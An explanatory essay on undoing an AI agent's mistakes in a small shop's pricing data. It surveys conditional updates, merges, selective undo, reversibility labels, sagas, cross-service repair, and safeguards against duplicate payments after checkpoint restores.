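Ben's $40 bundle price is based on the wrong lamp price. He added $36 and $4, but with the right lamp price the total would be $37. If the shop had stored the bundle's price as a formula instead of a number, correcting the lamp's price would have corrected the bundle's too.

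Ben's decision to sell the bundle at all is harder to deal with, because he made it after seeing the wrong price. A repair can rerun the nightly script because all of the script's input is in the database, but Ben also relied on what he remembered about stock, the season and his customers, which no log contains. Asking him on Thursday will produce a new decision, because he now knows about the error and may already have sold some bundles. Only Ben can make that decision, and it is probably more useful to the shop than a reconstruction of the old one.

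Designers of shared editors, in which several users work on one document, have faced this problem since the early 1990s. *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, by Prakash and Knister, describes one author revising a paper's abstract and a second author changing something elsewhere after reading the new abstract. If the first author then tries to undo the revision, the software could block the undo because the second author's change may depend on the revision, or it could allow the undo and keep that change. Prakash and Knister leave the choice to the designer, but their experience supported Abowd and Dix's principle that a system should not block an undo that the user could achieve by ordinary editing.

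In the shop, the principle means correcting the lamp's price and leaving the bundle on sale. This is a sensible default because it destroys nobody's work, but it leaves Ben's bundle at the wrong price until somebody tells him.

### Restoring a value only if nobody has changed it

The simplest safe repair checks each value before replacing it. For the lamp, the database command would be as follows.

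```
UPDATE products SET price = 33
WHERE name = 'lamp' AND price = 36;
```

The lamp still costs $36, so the command sets it to $33. The equivalent command for the mug would change nothing, because the mug costs $15 instead of the expected $12. The software could then list the mug so a person can decide its price.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a conditional update like this on a small database, after saving the old values. It restored the agent's row when nobody had made later changes or when somebody had changed a different row. When somebody had changed the same row, the update matched no rows and the later value survived. The database's own rollback command couldn't undo the agent's update, because that update had become permanent before the tool returned its result.

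If the condition compares the product's whole row, Ana's new description will block the correction of the lamp's price. If it compares only the price, it can miss a deliberate choice to keep the agent's value. Suppose the shop's owner decided on Wednesday that $36 was a good price for the lamp and saved it again. The value would be the same as the agent's, so the command would overwrite the owner's decision. A version number for each field, which goes up with every save, would show that someone had saved the price again.

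### Merging two sets of changes

A three-way merge handles many fields at once. It starts from the version the agent left behind and compares it with the repaired version, which differs only in its corrected prices, and the present version, which includes everyone's later work.

```
for each field:
    if the present value is still the agent's:
        take the repaired value
    else if the repair does not change the agent's value:
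        keep the present value
    else if the repaired and present values agree:
        keep that value
    else:
        report a conflict
```

| Field | Agent's version | Repaired version | Present version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp price | $36 | $33 | $36 | $33 |
| Lamp description | Old text | Old text | Ana's text | Ana's text |
| Mug price | $12 | $14 | $15 | Conflict |
| Bundle price | None | None | $40 | $40 |

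The merge handles the lamp correctly and flags the mug. But it keeps the bundle at $40 without warning, because it compares each field only with other versions of the same field.

Waghmare and Sufi compared merging with two other repair methods on small text files. In each test an agent edited a file, and in some tests somebody else edited it afterward. They tried each method in four situations, using four versions of the file that differed only in their characters and line endings, for a total of 48 results.

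| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edited the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Somebody edited another paragraph | Later edit erased | No repair; later edit kept | Agent's edit removed; later edit kept |
| Somebody edited the same line | Later edit erased | No repair; later edit kept | No repair; later edit kept |

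In the remaining situation, the software could not save a copy of the original, so it blocked the agent's edit in the first place.

All four versions of the file gave the same result every time, so the 48 results amount to about a dozen different tests. The edits were also made one at a time. The experiment shows that the methods work as designed, but not how often real colleagues edit the same line.

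In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, an agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the repair undid the agent's action by deleting the table, along with the colleague's row. The database then matched its original state, so a check that compared only the states before and after would have passed. When the researchers added a guard that checked for later changes, it postponed the deletion and kept the row. They conclude that a test of recovery should separately measure whether the mistake is gone and whether later legitimate work is still there. The whole-state rollbacks that most agent runtimes offer are bound to do badly on the second measure.

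### When an undo goes out of date

A repair can apply the opposite of the agent's action to the current value instead of restoring a saved one. Suppose the agent raised the mug's price by 20 percent, from $10 to $12. Dividing by 1.2 gives $10 again if nobody has changed the price since. But if Ana later set the price to $15, the undo that the runtime recorded is no longer correct, because dividing by 1.2 gives $12.50, a price nobody chose.

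The right price depends on what Ana meant by her edit. If she wanted the mug to cost $15 regardless of the old price, it should stay at $15. If she was adding $3 for gift wrapping, it should cost $13, the original $10 plus her $3.

Prakash and Knister solved a version of this problem for text editors. Their method, selective undo, reaches the equivalent of Retro's ideal repaired state without rerunning anything. It moves the unwanted operation forward through the history, swapping it with each later operation and adjusting both so that the result stays the same. When the unwanted operation reaches the end, the software applies its inverse.

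For example, one user inserts "x" at position 4 of "abcd", giving "abcxd", and another then inserts "y" at position 1, giving "yabcxd". To undo the first insertion, the software swaps the order of the two operations, which turns the first into "insert x at position 5". It then deletes the character at position 5, leaving "yabcd". Deleting the character at position 4 would remove "c" instead.

If two operations can't be reordered, the software reports a conflict and blocks the undo. This happened too often in DistEdit, Prakash and Knister's toolkit for group editors. If Ann deleted a phrase one character at a time and Bob then typed something right after it, Ann could not get any of her phrase back. When the researchers loosened the rule, some undos produced the wrong text. For example, deleting "b" and "c" from "abcd" and then undoing both could produce "acbd". They fixed this by recording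 a unique marker for each point of insertion or deletion, but real conflicts remained, such as when one user rewrites another's words.

Berlage's *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* proposes a simpler rule, which applies the reversal to the current state whenever that is meaningful, whatever has happened since the original action. It argues that users find this more natural. The rule avoids refusing many undo requests, but it does little to protect the mug's price. Setting a price back to $10 is always meaningful, so the reversal would probably erase Ana's $15.

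Products and research designs still handle a case like the mug's differently. Stewen and Kleppmann (2024), in *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers*, tested Google Sheets, Google Slides, the online versions of Excel and PowerPoint, Figma and Miro. In each test, one user changed a value, a second user changed it again, and the first user then pressed undo. Miro refused the undo. The others restored the value from before the first change, which erased the second user's work. In *Baseline* (2025), a research design for versioning data, such an undo has no effect because somebody has since overwritten the value. Undoing the agent's update to the mug would therefore restore $10 in Google Sheets, be refused in Miro and leave the price at $15 in Baseline. Baseline's result is the best of the three for the shop, since an undo on Thursday should not silently erase what Ana did on Wednesday.

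Researchers have designed many algorithms for selective undo, some of which can undo any operation, according to *A Constraint-based Approach for Generating Transformation Patterns* (2015). But Yu wrote in *Introducing Selective Undo Features in a Collaborative Editor* (2016) that after nearly three decades of work, collaborative editing still had no practical support for selective undo.

### Undo commands written by a model

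In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied agents that modify their own settings, tools and other supporting software. For each of 600 tasks, a model wrote a change and a program to undo it. The change worked in 478 tasks, but in 197 of these, or 41 percent, the undo failed when the researchers checked it across a range of starting states. In most of the 197, the language the model had to use for the undo lacked the necessary commands, such as one to put items back in their places in an ordered list.

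A second experiment is closer to the shop's problem. In each of 300 new tasks, the researchers made one change, then a legitimate change, and tried to undo only the first.

| Method | Success when the later change was elsewhere | Success when it was in the same group of settings or list |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a full copy of the earlier state | 0% | 0% |
| Restore only the saved values that the first change affected | 100% | 53% |
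| Run an undo program written by a model | 81% | 44% |

Even in the last column, the later change affected a different item from the first, so a perfect method could have kept it. One likely reason for the failures is that a saved copy of a list lacks any item somebody added afterward, so restoring the copy deletes that item. The model's program never succeeded in a case where restoring the saved values failed. All these changes happened in a simulated system, and software generated the later ones, so the percentages would not carry over to a real office. But they are a reason to save each product's old price separately rather than ask the agent to write an undo command, which is how GoEx's reversal method works.

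Ordinary tools have the same weakness. Git stores work as a series of commits, and a common way to undo a commit is to go back by one commit. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent make a commit and then had a contributor make another. Going back by one removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's. The contributor's file was still on the disk.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi's main proposal is to label each action, before the agent takes it, by how reversible it is. The shop examples are additions to their proposal.

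| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely | Looking up a price |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify | Editing a private draft after saving the old text |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Placing an order with a fixed cancellation fee |
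| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Changing a colleague's access rights |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or make up for it | Never act without authorization | Emailing a quote to a customer |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions.

1. Somebody or something has recorded the earlier state in full.
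2. Whoever is acting already has the power to write that state back, without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Monday's update could have met all three conditions on Monday morning if the shop had saved the old prices. It stopped meeting the third on Wednesday, when the second agent quoted wrong prices to customers. Ben's bundle doesn't break any of the conditions, because Ben is not an outsider. The label is therefore a poor guide to how much work a repair will take on Thursday. The software assigns it before the action, when nobody has built on the result. Waghmare and Sufi recognize this gap and say anyone who claims an action is restorable should also show how later work will be protected, but their software leaves that to whoever deploys it.

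They also published a registry that applies the classes to 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers. It puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. An AI system helped draft and audit these labels, and the human check was weak. One of the two researchers reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. He rated nine himself, one of them on an AI's recommendation, and approved AI-proposed ratings for the other 139 in batches. Even so, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe than the registry's.

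The review's results look worst for the tools marked restorable (R1). It covered all 31 and agreed with the registry on only one, moving 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. Some of these differences come from assumptions about whether an outsider might have noticed the change, and Waghmare and Sufi rightly say that the match rate does not measure accuracy. Still, a wrong label matters most in R1, because it is the only class in which the agent may change something without asking.

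The labels do not save people many interruptions either. On 1,209 harmless recorded runs, Waghmare and Sufi's policy would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. The policy did better on recorded attacks. It would have asked before the harmful action in all 29 runs the researchers could analyse, while the simpler rule would have done so in 18. That advantage disappeared when they treated visits to web pages as ordinary reading.

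### One history for people and agents

If the shop's database worked like Cassette-Editor, Zeng and Zhong's video editor, Monday's update would stay in the history, and Thursday's repair would appear after it as another step that sets the lamp's price to $33. Anybody could see what had happened, and if the repair was wrong, somebody could undo it too.

The editor applies the same checks to people's edits and the agent's. Each time the agent reads the project, it also receives a version number, and the editor rejects any change the agent has not based on its own reading of the current version. If someone undoes a few steps and then makes a new edit, the editor keeps the undone steps on a separate branch that the user can switch back to.

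However, reverting an earlier step is "the model's work", as Zeng and Zhong put it, and the model has to take later edits into account. All 12 of their trials of this kind succeeded, compared with 3 of 12 when the agent had only basic tools. But the agent always reversed a step that the user had made by hand, and where the requests mentioned later work to keep, it was a caption or two that the user had added separately. These trials are closest to the lamp's description, the easiest of the shop's four cases.

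The editor avoids clashes by giving the agent a lease, the sole right to make changes until it finishes or pauses. If a person edits the project during a pause, the agent cannot continue that run. A lease would be useful in a repair, because otherwise Ana could change the mug's price between the software's check and its write. Waghmare and Sufi did not test for such collisions.

A repair that needs Ben's opinion might take a day, though, and the shop can't stop everyone from editing for that long. It would be better to work out the repair and collect the answers without a lease, then take the lease for a few seconds to recheck every value and make the changes.

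### Who approves a change to somebody else's work

Cassette-Editor's agent can undo whole steps, whoever made them, although a user can protect parts of the project from it. Most shared editors are more cautious. Stewen and Kleppmann point out that an undo that reverses anybody's latest change relies on users knowing what their colleagues are doing. Somebody might press undo, see nothing happen, and not realize that a colleague's work on another page has disappeared. The colleague would see a change vanish for no apparent reason.

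Prakash and Knister found the same confusion in DistEdit, but they also found cases where a group wanted to discard everybody's recent changes. For these, they suggest a mode in which everyone sees the same part of the document and one person at a time can undo for the whole group. This mode suits a meeting better than a shop whose staff work at different hours.

Being able to edit a record is therefore not enough to justify changing a colleague's work in it, and the shop could require different approvals for its four cases. Correcting the lamp's price does not change Ana's description, so she needs at most a notice. For the mug, the shop should ask Ana first, because she knows where the $15 came from. If she meant to enter the supplier's figure, she can accept $14. If she wanted a higher margin, the disagreement is about pricing, and the owner should settle it. Ben should decide the bundle's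 price and whether to keep selling it.

People can't make a sensible decision to approve a repair from a request to "restore 11 prices" alone. Prakash and Knister suggest showing users the effect of an undo before it reverses other people's operations, perhaps by letting them switch it on and off several times while the screen highlights the affected parts. They call this an unexplored question of interface design, and DistEdit only reported the conflict and moved on to an older operation. In the shop, Ben would need to see something like the following.

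| What Ben needs to know | In his case |
|---|---|
| What was wrong, and since when | The lamp's price, since Monday |
| What he saw, and what he should have seen | $36; $33 |
| What he made from it | A bundle at $40 |
| What the software proposes | $37 |
| What else would change | The bundle's entry in the next price list |
| What he can choose | Accept $37, keep $40, set another price or withdraw the bundle |

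The software should present "he made the bundle from this price" as a guess unless the record supports it. It should also offer to keep the $40 price, because Ben may think it is a good price whatever the lamp costs. A form with only an "Approve" button would push him toward a decision he has not made.

If Ben is away, somebody has to choose for him. The owner could take the bundle off sale until he returns, which might lose a few sales, or change its price to $37. Either is better than deleting the bundle, because Ben can reverse the change later with one edit.

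This arrangement is manageable because the shop has only one bundle and one disputed price. If hundreds of people in a company had used a wrong figure, asking each of them separately would take a lot of time, and many would probably approve whatever the software proposed. Grouping the questions by cause would reduce the number. For instance, one manager could decide how to reprice every bundle that contains the lamp. The manager would then be deciding for colleagues whose reasons are not in the record, so those colleagues should be told what changed and be able to reverse it.

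## Effects that have already left the system

Retro's approach works best when few effects leave the system, or when somebody can compensate for those that do. In the shop, three quotes went out by email on Wednesday, and the customers may have acted on them by Thursday.

| The customer asked for | Quote sent | With the right prices |
|---|---|---|
| Three lamps | $108, at $36 each | $99, at $33 each |
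| The cheaper of a mug and a cup | The mug, at $12 | The cup, at $13, because the mug costs $14 or $15 |
| Ten kettles | $180, at $20 each less a 10 percent discount | $225, at $25 each less the same discount |

Once an effect has left the system, the shop can compensate the customer, tell the customer about it, or accept it. The best choice depends partly on what the customer has done since. If the lamp customer has paid, the shop can refund her $9, and if she hasn't, a corrected quote is enough. The shop should tell the second customer that the cup is cheaper, because he may have chosen the mug only for its price. If the third customer has accepted the quote, the shop might honor it and lose $45. If it asks her for the difference, it could lose her business, and she may be entitled to refuse.

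The shop should record whatever it decides. Otherwise the $180 sale will look like a leftover error, and somebody may try to correct it again.

### Payments and disclosures

A refund can offset a wrong charge because one dollar is as good as another. Once the lamp customer has her $9 back, she is where she would have been, apart from a few days without the money and an extra line on her bank statement.

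No later action offsets a disclosure in this way. Suppose the second agent had pasted another customer's home address into a quote. The shop could apologize, ask the recipient to delete the email and warn the other customer, but the recipient would still have read the address. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) lists disclosures, along with irreversible payments, messages and physical actions, as effects for which compensation is weaker than prevention.

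The owner of disclosed information can sometimes make it useless. In January 2011, the software hosting site SourceForge reset the passwords of two million accounts after a break-in, according to Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich in *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*. Its administrators had found signs of an attempt to collect passwords and could not tell whether it had worked. Users had to choose new passwords, but the old ones no longer gave access to the accounts. A home address is harder to replace, so the best protection is to keep it out of the model's input, as the earlier plan for writing quotes would do.

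### Sagas

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long transaction made of steps that take effect one at a time, each with a compensating step. If a step fails, the software compensates for the finished steps in reverse order.

```
all steps succeed:      T1, T2, ..., Tn
step j+1 fails:         T1, ..., Tj,  then  Cj, ..., C1
```

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, and then emails a confirmation. The flight is refundable, but the hotel charges a cancellation fee. If the car reservation fails, a saga cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller has no trip and has paid a fee, which is acceptable but not the state they started from. If the confirmation email has already gone out, no compensating step can recall it.

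Compensation can also fail. The hotel's website may be down when the agent tries to cancel, or the developer may never have written a step to cancel the booking. Atomix, a runtime built by Mohammadi and colleagues, labels such effects "unresolved" and reports them to an operator.

Even a successful cancellation may come too late. The hotel holds the room from the moment the agent reserves it, so it may turn away another guest before the cancellation arrives. The shop's lamp customer may have bought her lamps elsewhere because $108 was too much, and a corrected quote on Thursday won't bring back the sale.

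A compensating action can also have effects of its own. A correction about the kettles might reach the third customer after she has promised her own client a price based on $180. If the shop sent corrections to all 25 customers who might have received a wrong price, it would confuse the 22 whose quotes were right.

Sagas suit failures that the software detects while it is still running. The second agent's steps all succeeded, so a saga would not have triggered any compensating actions on Wednesday.

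### Asking another company to repair its records

The three customers read their email themselves. If one of them had used a purchasing system that automatically requested prices from the shop's system, a repair could in principle have continued into that system.

DARE, which Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich described in 2012, extends Retro to several machines but assumes that they all have the same administrators. The machines share a secret key, and any of them can start a repair on another. The researchers noted that machines whose owners do not trust each other would need unforgeable identifiers, and each owner would need a policy on which repair requests to allow. A machine might send another machine a complete proposed change to a past message instead of starting a rollback there.

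*Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, a system that follows much of this outline. Each service that runs Aire keeps its own log and attaches an identifier to every request and response it sends. When a service repairs its data and finds that it sent another service something wrong, it sends that service one of four messages. The shop examples here are not from the paper.

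| Message | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | An earlier request was wrong; use this one | The shop ordered 100 kettles from its supplier and meant 10 |
| Delete | The request should never have existed | The shop should not have ordered kettles at all |
| Create | A request is missing from the past; carry it out between these two earlier ones | The shop forgot to cancel a standing order |
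| Replace response | An earlier answer was wrong; use this one | The shop's system gave the price of a kettle as $20 instead of $25 |

The receiving service decides whether to allow the repair. If it does, it reruns whatever depended on the old message and sends repair messages where needed. Aire has no central coordinator, because there is no party that every service trusts. It repairs what it can without waiting for offline services and queues the remaining messages.

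Each service decides who may request a repair. It might require stronger proof of identity than for an ordinary request, or refuse an application that the user has since removed. If the shop's system had placed an order on a user's behalf and no longer had that user's login, the repair would wait until the user logged in again.

Even if the shop proves its identity, it may not be entitled to the change. A "replace response" message about the kettles would add $45 to a price the customer had already accepted, so her company would have good reason to refuse. The same message about the lamps would save its recipient $9. A purchasing system could sensibly accept reductions automatically and refer increases to a person.

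While repairs spread, some services have the corrected data and others still have the old data. Chandra and colleagues therefore require a repair to look like ordinary requests that another client is making now. To the purchasing system, the repair would look like the kettle's price rising from $20 to $25, which the system needs to be able to handle anyway.

In tests on web applications, Aire recovered from four staged intrusions. It increased processor use by 19 to 30 percent on Askbot, a question-and-answer site, and stored 6 to 9 KB per request. Adapting each application took fewer than 100 lines of server code. However, the other service must also run Aire; otherwise, Aire can only notify an administrator. The prototype doesn't support web browsers, so it could not trace how a wrong price shown in a customer's browser affected what she did next.

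### Paying twice after a restore

A restore can also cause an agent to repeat an effect that has already left the system. Suppose the shop asks an agent to send the lamp customer her $9. Payment services usually guard against repeats with an idempotency key, a reference that the caller attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the result of the first instead of paying again. This works for ordinary programs, which can save a request and send it again unchanged. But an agent restored to a checkpoint from before the payment writes the request again and may attach a different key, in which case the service could pay the customer twice.

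Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how a payment can go out twice.

1. The runtime saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up a reference number and sends $500 to Bob. The bank pays.
3. A later step crashes, and the runtime restores the checkpoint. The agent's context no longer contains the payment.
4. The agent sends Bob $500 again with a new reference number. The bank has no record of that number, so it pays again.

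In one experiment, Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B made a payment through a simulated bank. The payment went out twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The checkpoint was placed just before the payment, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a restore would return an agent to such a point in practice.

Recorded replay, as in AgentRewind, protects the steps before the checkpoint, but the agent carries out the later steps again and can repeat their effects. Zheng and colleagues found user reports of related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they examined, including emails that CrewAI sent twice and repeated charges in n8n. None of the frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Wang and colleagues add that frameworks often do not record which effects have already left the system, so a restored agent may have no way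 to check.

One-time approvals have a similar problem. If a manager approves one refund and the agent uses that approval, restoring an earlier checkpoint gives the agent an unused copy. The service has to keep its own list of used approvals to recognize the copy.

### Keeping a log that the restore does not reset

The first remedy is to keep a log of released effects outside the state that a restore resets. Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, which would log every irreversible call with its arguments and intercept each new call after a restore. If the new call has the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence returns the stored reply without contacting the bank. If the purpose differs, such as a payment to Carol instead of Bob, it blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier entry and requires it to open a new branch explicitly. If the call would reuse a spent approval, it warns the agent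 first. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes Crab, a system that also gives a restored agent stored responses so that it does not repeat finished actions.

In ACRFence, which Zheng and colleagues have not yet built, a small language model would judge whether two calls have the same purpose. It would ignore differences in reference numbers and times but not in amounts or recipients. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model could misjudge a call. Some cases would be hard for anyone to judge from the calls alone. For example, two $9 refunds to one customer could be a repeat or could be for separate orders. Trofimov and Novikov found the same difficulty in AppWorld.

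### Identifying the action

A runtime can avoid this guesswork by assigning the identifiers itself. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* that the text of the calls is not enough to tell whether a restored call refers to an earlier action or a new one. Two histories can contain the same calls, actions and approvals but need opposite answers, because they differ in which call belongs to which action. For example, a restored request to "approve purchase 42" might refer to an existing approval or ask for a new one.

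In the paper's main example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval, chooses supplier R and authorizes the payment. It then restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L. A runtime that used only the restored files might ask the school to approve the purchase again, or let the agent pay L as well. The paper's runtime keeps a record that the agent cannot change. The repeated approval request has the same identifier as the first, so the runtime reuses the existing approval. The payment to L has a different identifier from the payment to R, but the school's policy allows only one of the two payments, so the runtime blocks the payment to L.

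The runtime applies the same check before it lets an agent restore a checkpoint, split its work into branches or merge them. It works out every way the task could still finish without breaking the policy, and rejects the change if none remains. If another call goes through in the meantime, it checks again. The proofs cover the finite version of this method, and Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, verified the central ones. The checker took 0.11 to 53.47 milliseconds to approve changes to workflows with 2 to 128 possible results. These tests measured only the checker, not how often a working agent would have a change rejected.

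The method works only if somebody describes the workflow in advance and every call passes through the runtime. Both conditions are reasonable for the second agent's quotes. The runtime could identify one action as "quote for enquiry 6" and treat any further attempt at it as a repeat, however the model words the email. A repair needs a different identifier, such as "correction to enquiry 6", because the new email should go out even though the old one already has. The log then prevents a restart from sending the correction twice.

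Identifiers still leave a gap if the runtime crashes after sending an email but before recording it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime of the same name that does not resend the email unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. If the outcome is unclear, it saves the details for a person to investigate. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* applies the same caution to spending by counting a payment against the agent's budget when its outcome is uncertain. Both approaches risk omitting an effect to avoid duplicating it. This is right for refunds, since a customer will complain if hers doesn't arrive, but it could be wrong for an urgent warning, which is usually harmless to send twice.

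### Holding effects back

The third remedy is to delay sending anything irreversible until the run has been accepted. The three remedies can be combined in a procedure like this one.

```
when the agent asks to send something:
    assign an identifier and save the request as "pending"
    tell the agent that the request is queued

when the run is accepted:
    for each pending request:
        mark it "sending", send it, save the reply, mark it "sent"

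when the run is abandoned:
    cancel the pending requests
    compensate for reversible effects that have already happened

after a crash or restore:
    pending:   keep holding it
    sending:   send again only with evidence that the first attempt failed;
               otherwise ask a person
    sent:      return the saved reply
```

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether holding effects back prevents unwanted emails. Their workflow produced an email and then had to be abandoned for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or a failed tool. They ran it 500 times with each method.

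| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Atomix, holding the email | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |

Atomix and every method it was compared with sent all 500 emails that should have gone out. Like Atomix, two of the other methods sent no unwanted emails, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row matters most to anyone who installs such a system, because Atomix relies on a developer to label each tool correctly. Waghmare and Sufi's experience with their own labels suggests that this is hard.

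Even when a system holds effects back, some can succeed while others fail. If a run has three emails to send and the third fails permanently, the first two have already gone out. Atomix records which ones were sent and then stops.

The shop's bigger difficulty is deciding when to accept a run. Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 jobs in which an agent would break a rule, for instance by deleting too many files in a cleanup. Cordon stopped all 45 before the effect became permanent. But its rules concern secrets, permissions and sensitive changes, and the second agent broke none of them. It was allowed to email customers, and the prices it quoted matched the database. Cordon would have released all three wrong quotes. Atomix lets operators add their own tests, so the shop could have compared each quoted price with the supplier's spreadsheet, if the test read the right column.

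### Who waits, and for how long

The runtime usually has to hold an effect only briefly, until the run and any earlier work on the same data finish. When four agents worked on the same orders, Atomix added no measurable wait, while locking the whole workflow made them wait 112 milliseconds on average. But an agent that hangs can hold up others until it reaches a time limit.

On the 45 jobs, the average time rose from 25.55 seconds with no protection to 31.35 seconds when Cordon asked for approval once per job and always got it. Without the time spent waiting for approval, the jobs ran about a quarter faster than with no protection, partly because the agent made fewer model calls. These figures imply that each approval took about 12 seconds. A shop owner might take an hour to respond while serving a customer, or all night if asleep.

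The agent may also need an effect to happen before it can continue. If the second agent has to ask a customer which color of lamp she wants, the runtime can't hold the question until the run ends, because the run can't end without her answer. Atomix allows the shop to treat the question and the quote as separate transactions, so the question could go out at once and the runtime would hold only the quote.

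The shop could have stopped the three quotes only by holding them until Thursday, when somebody found the error. Suppose the wrong quotes cost the shop $50, and a day's delay costs it $2 per quote in lost sales. Holding Wednesday's 30 quotes for a day would have cost $60 to save $50. Nobody knew on Wednesday that anything was wrong, so the shop would have had to hold its quotes every day, including days when the prices were right.

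Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is a much better trade-off, because people rarely need data deleted quickly. The shop could look for a similar step to delay. If the runtime had held Monday's price update until somebody compared a few of the new prices with the spreadsheet, staff would have worked with the old prices for an hour or two. The shop would have lost a little money on products whose prices had gone up, but no customer would have had to wait for a quote.
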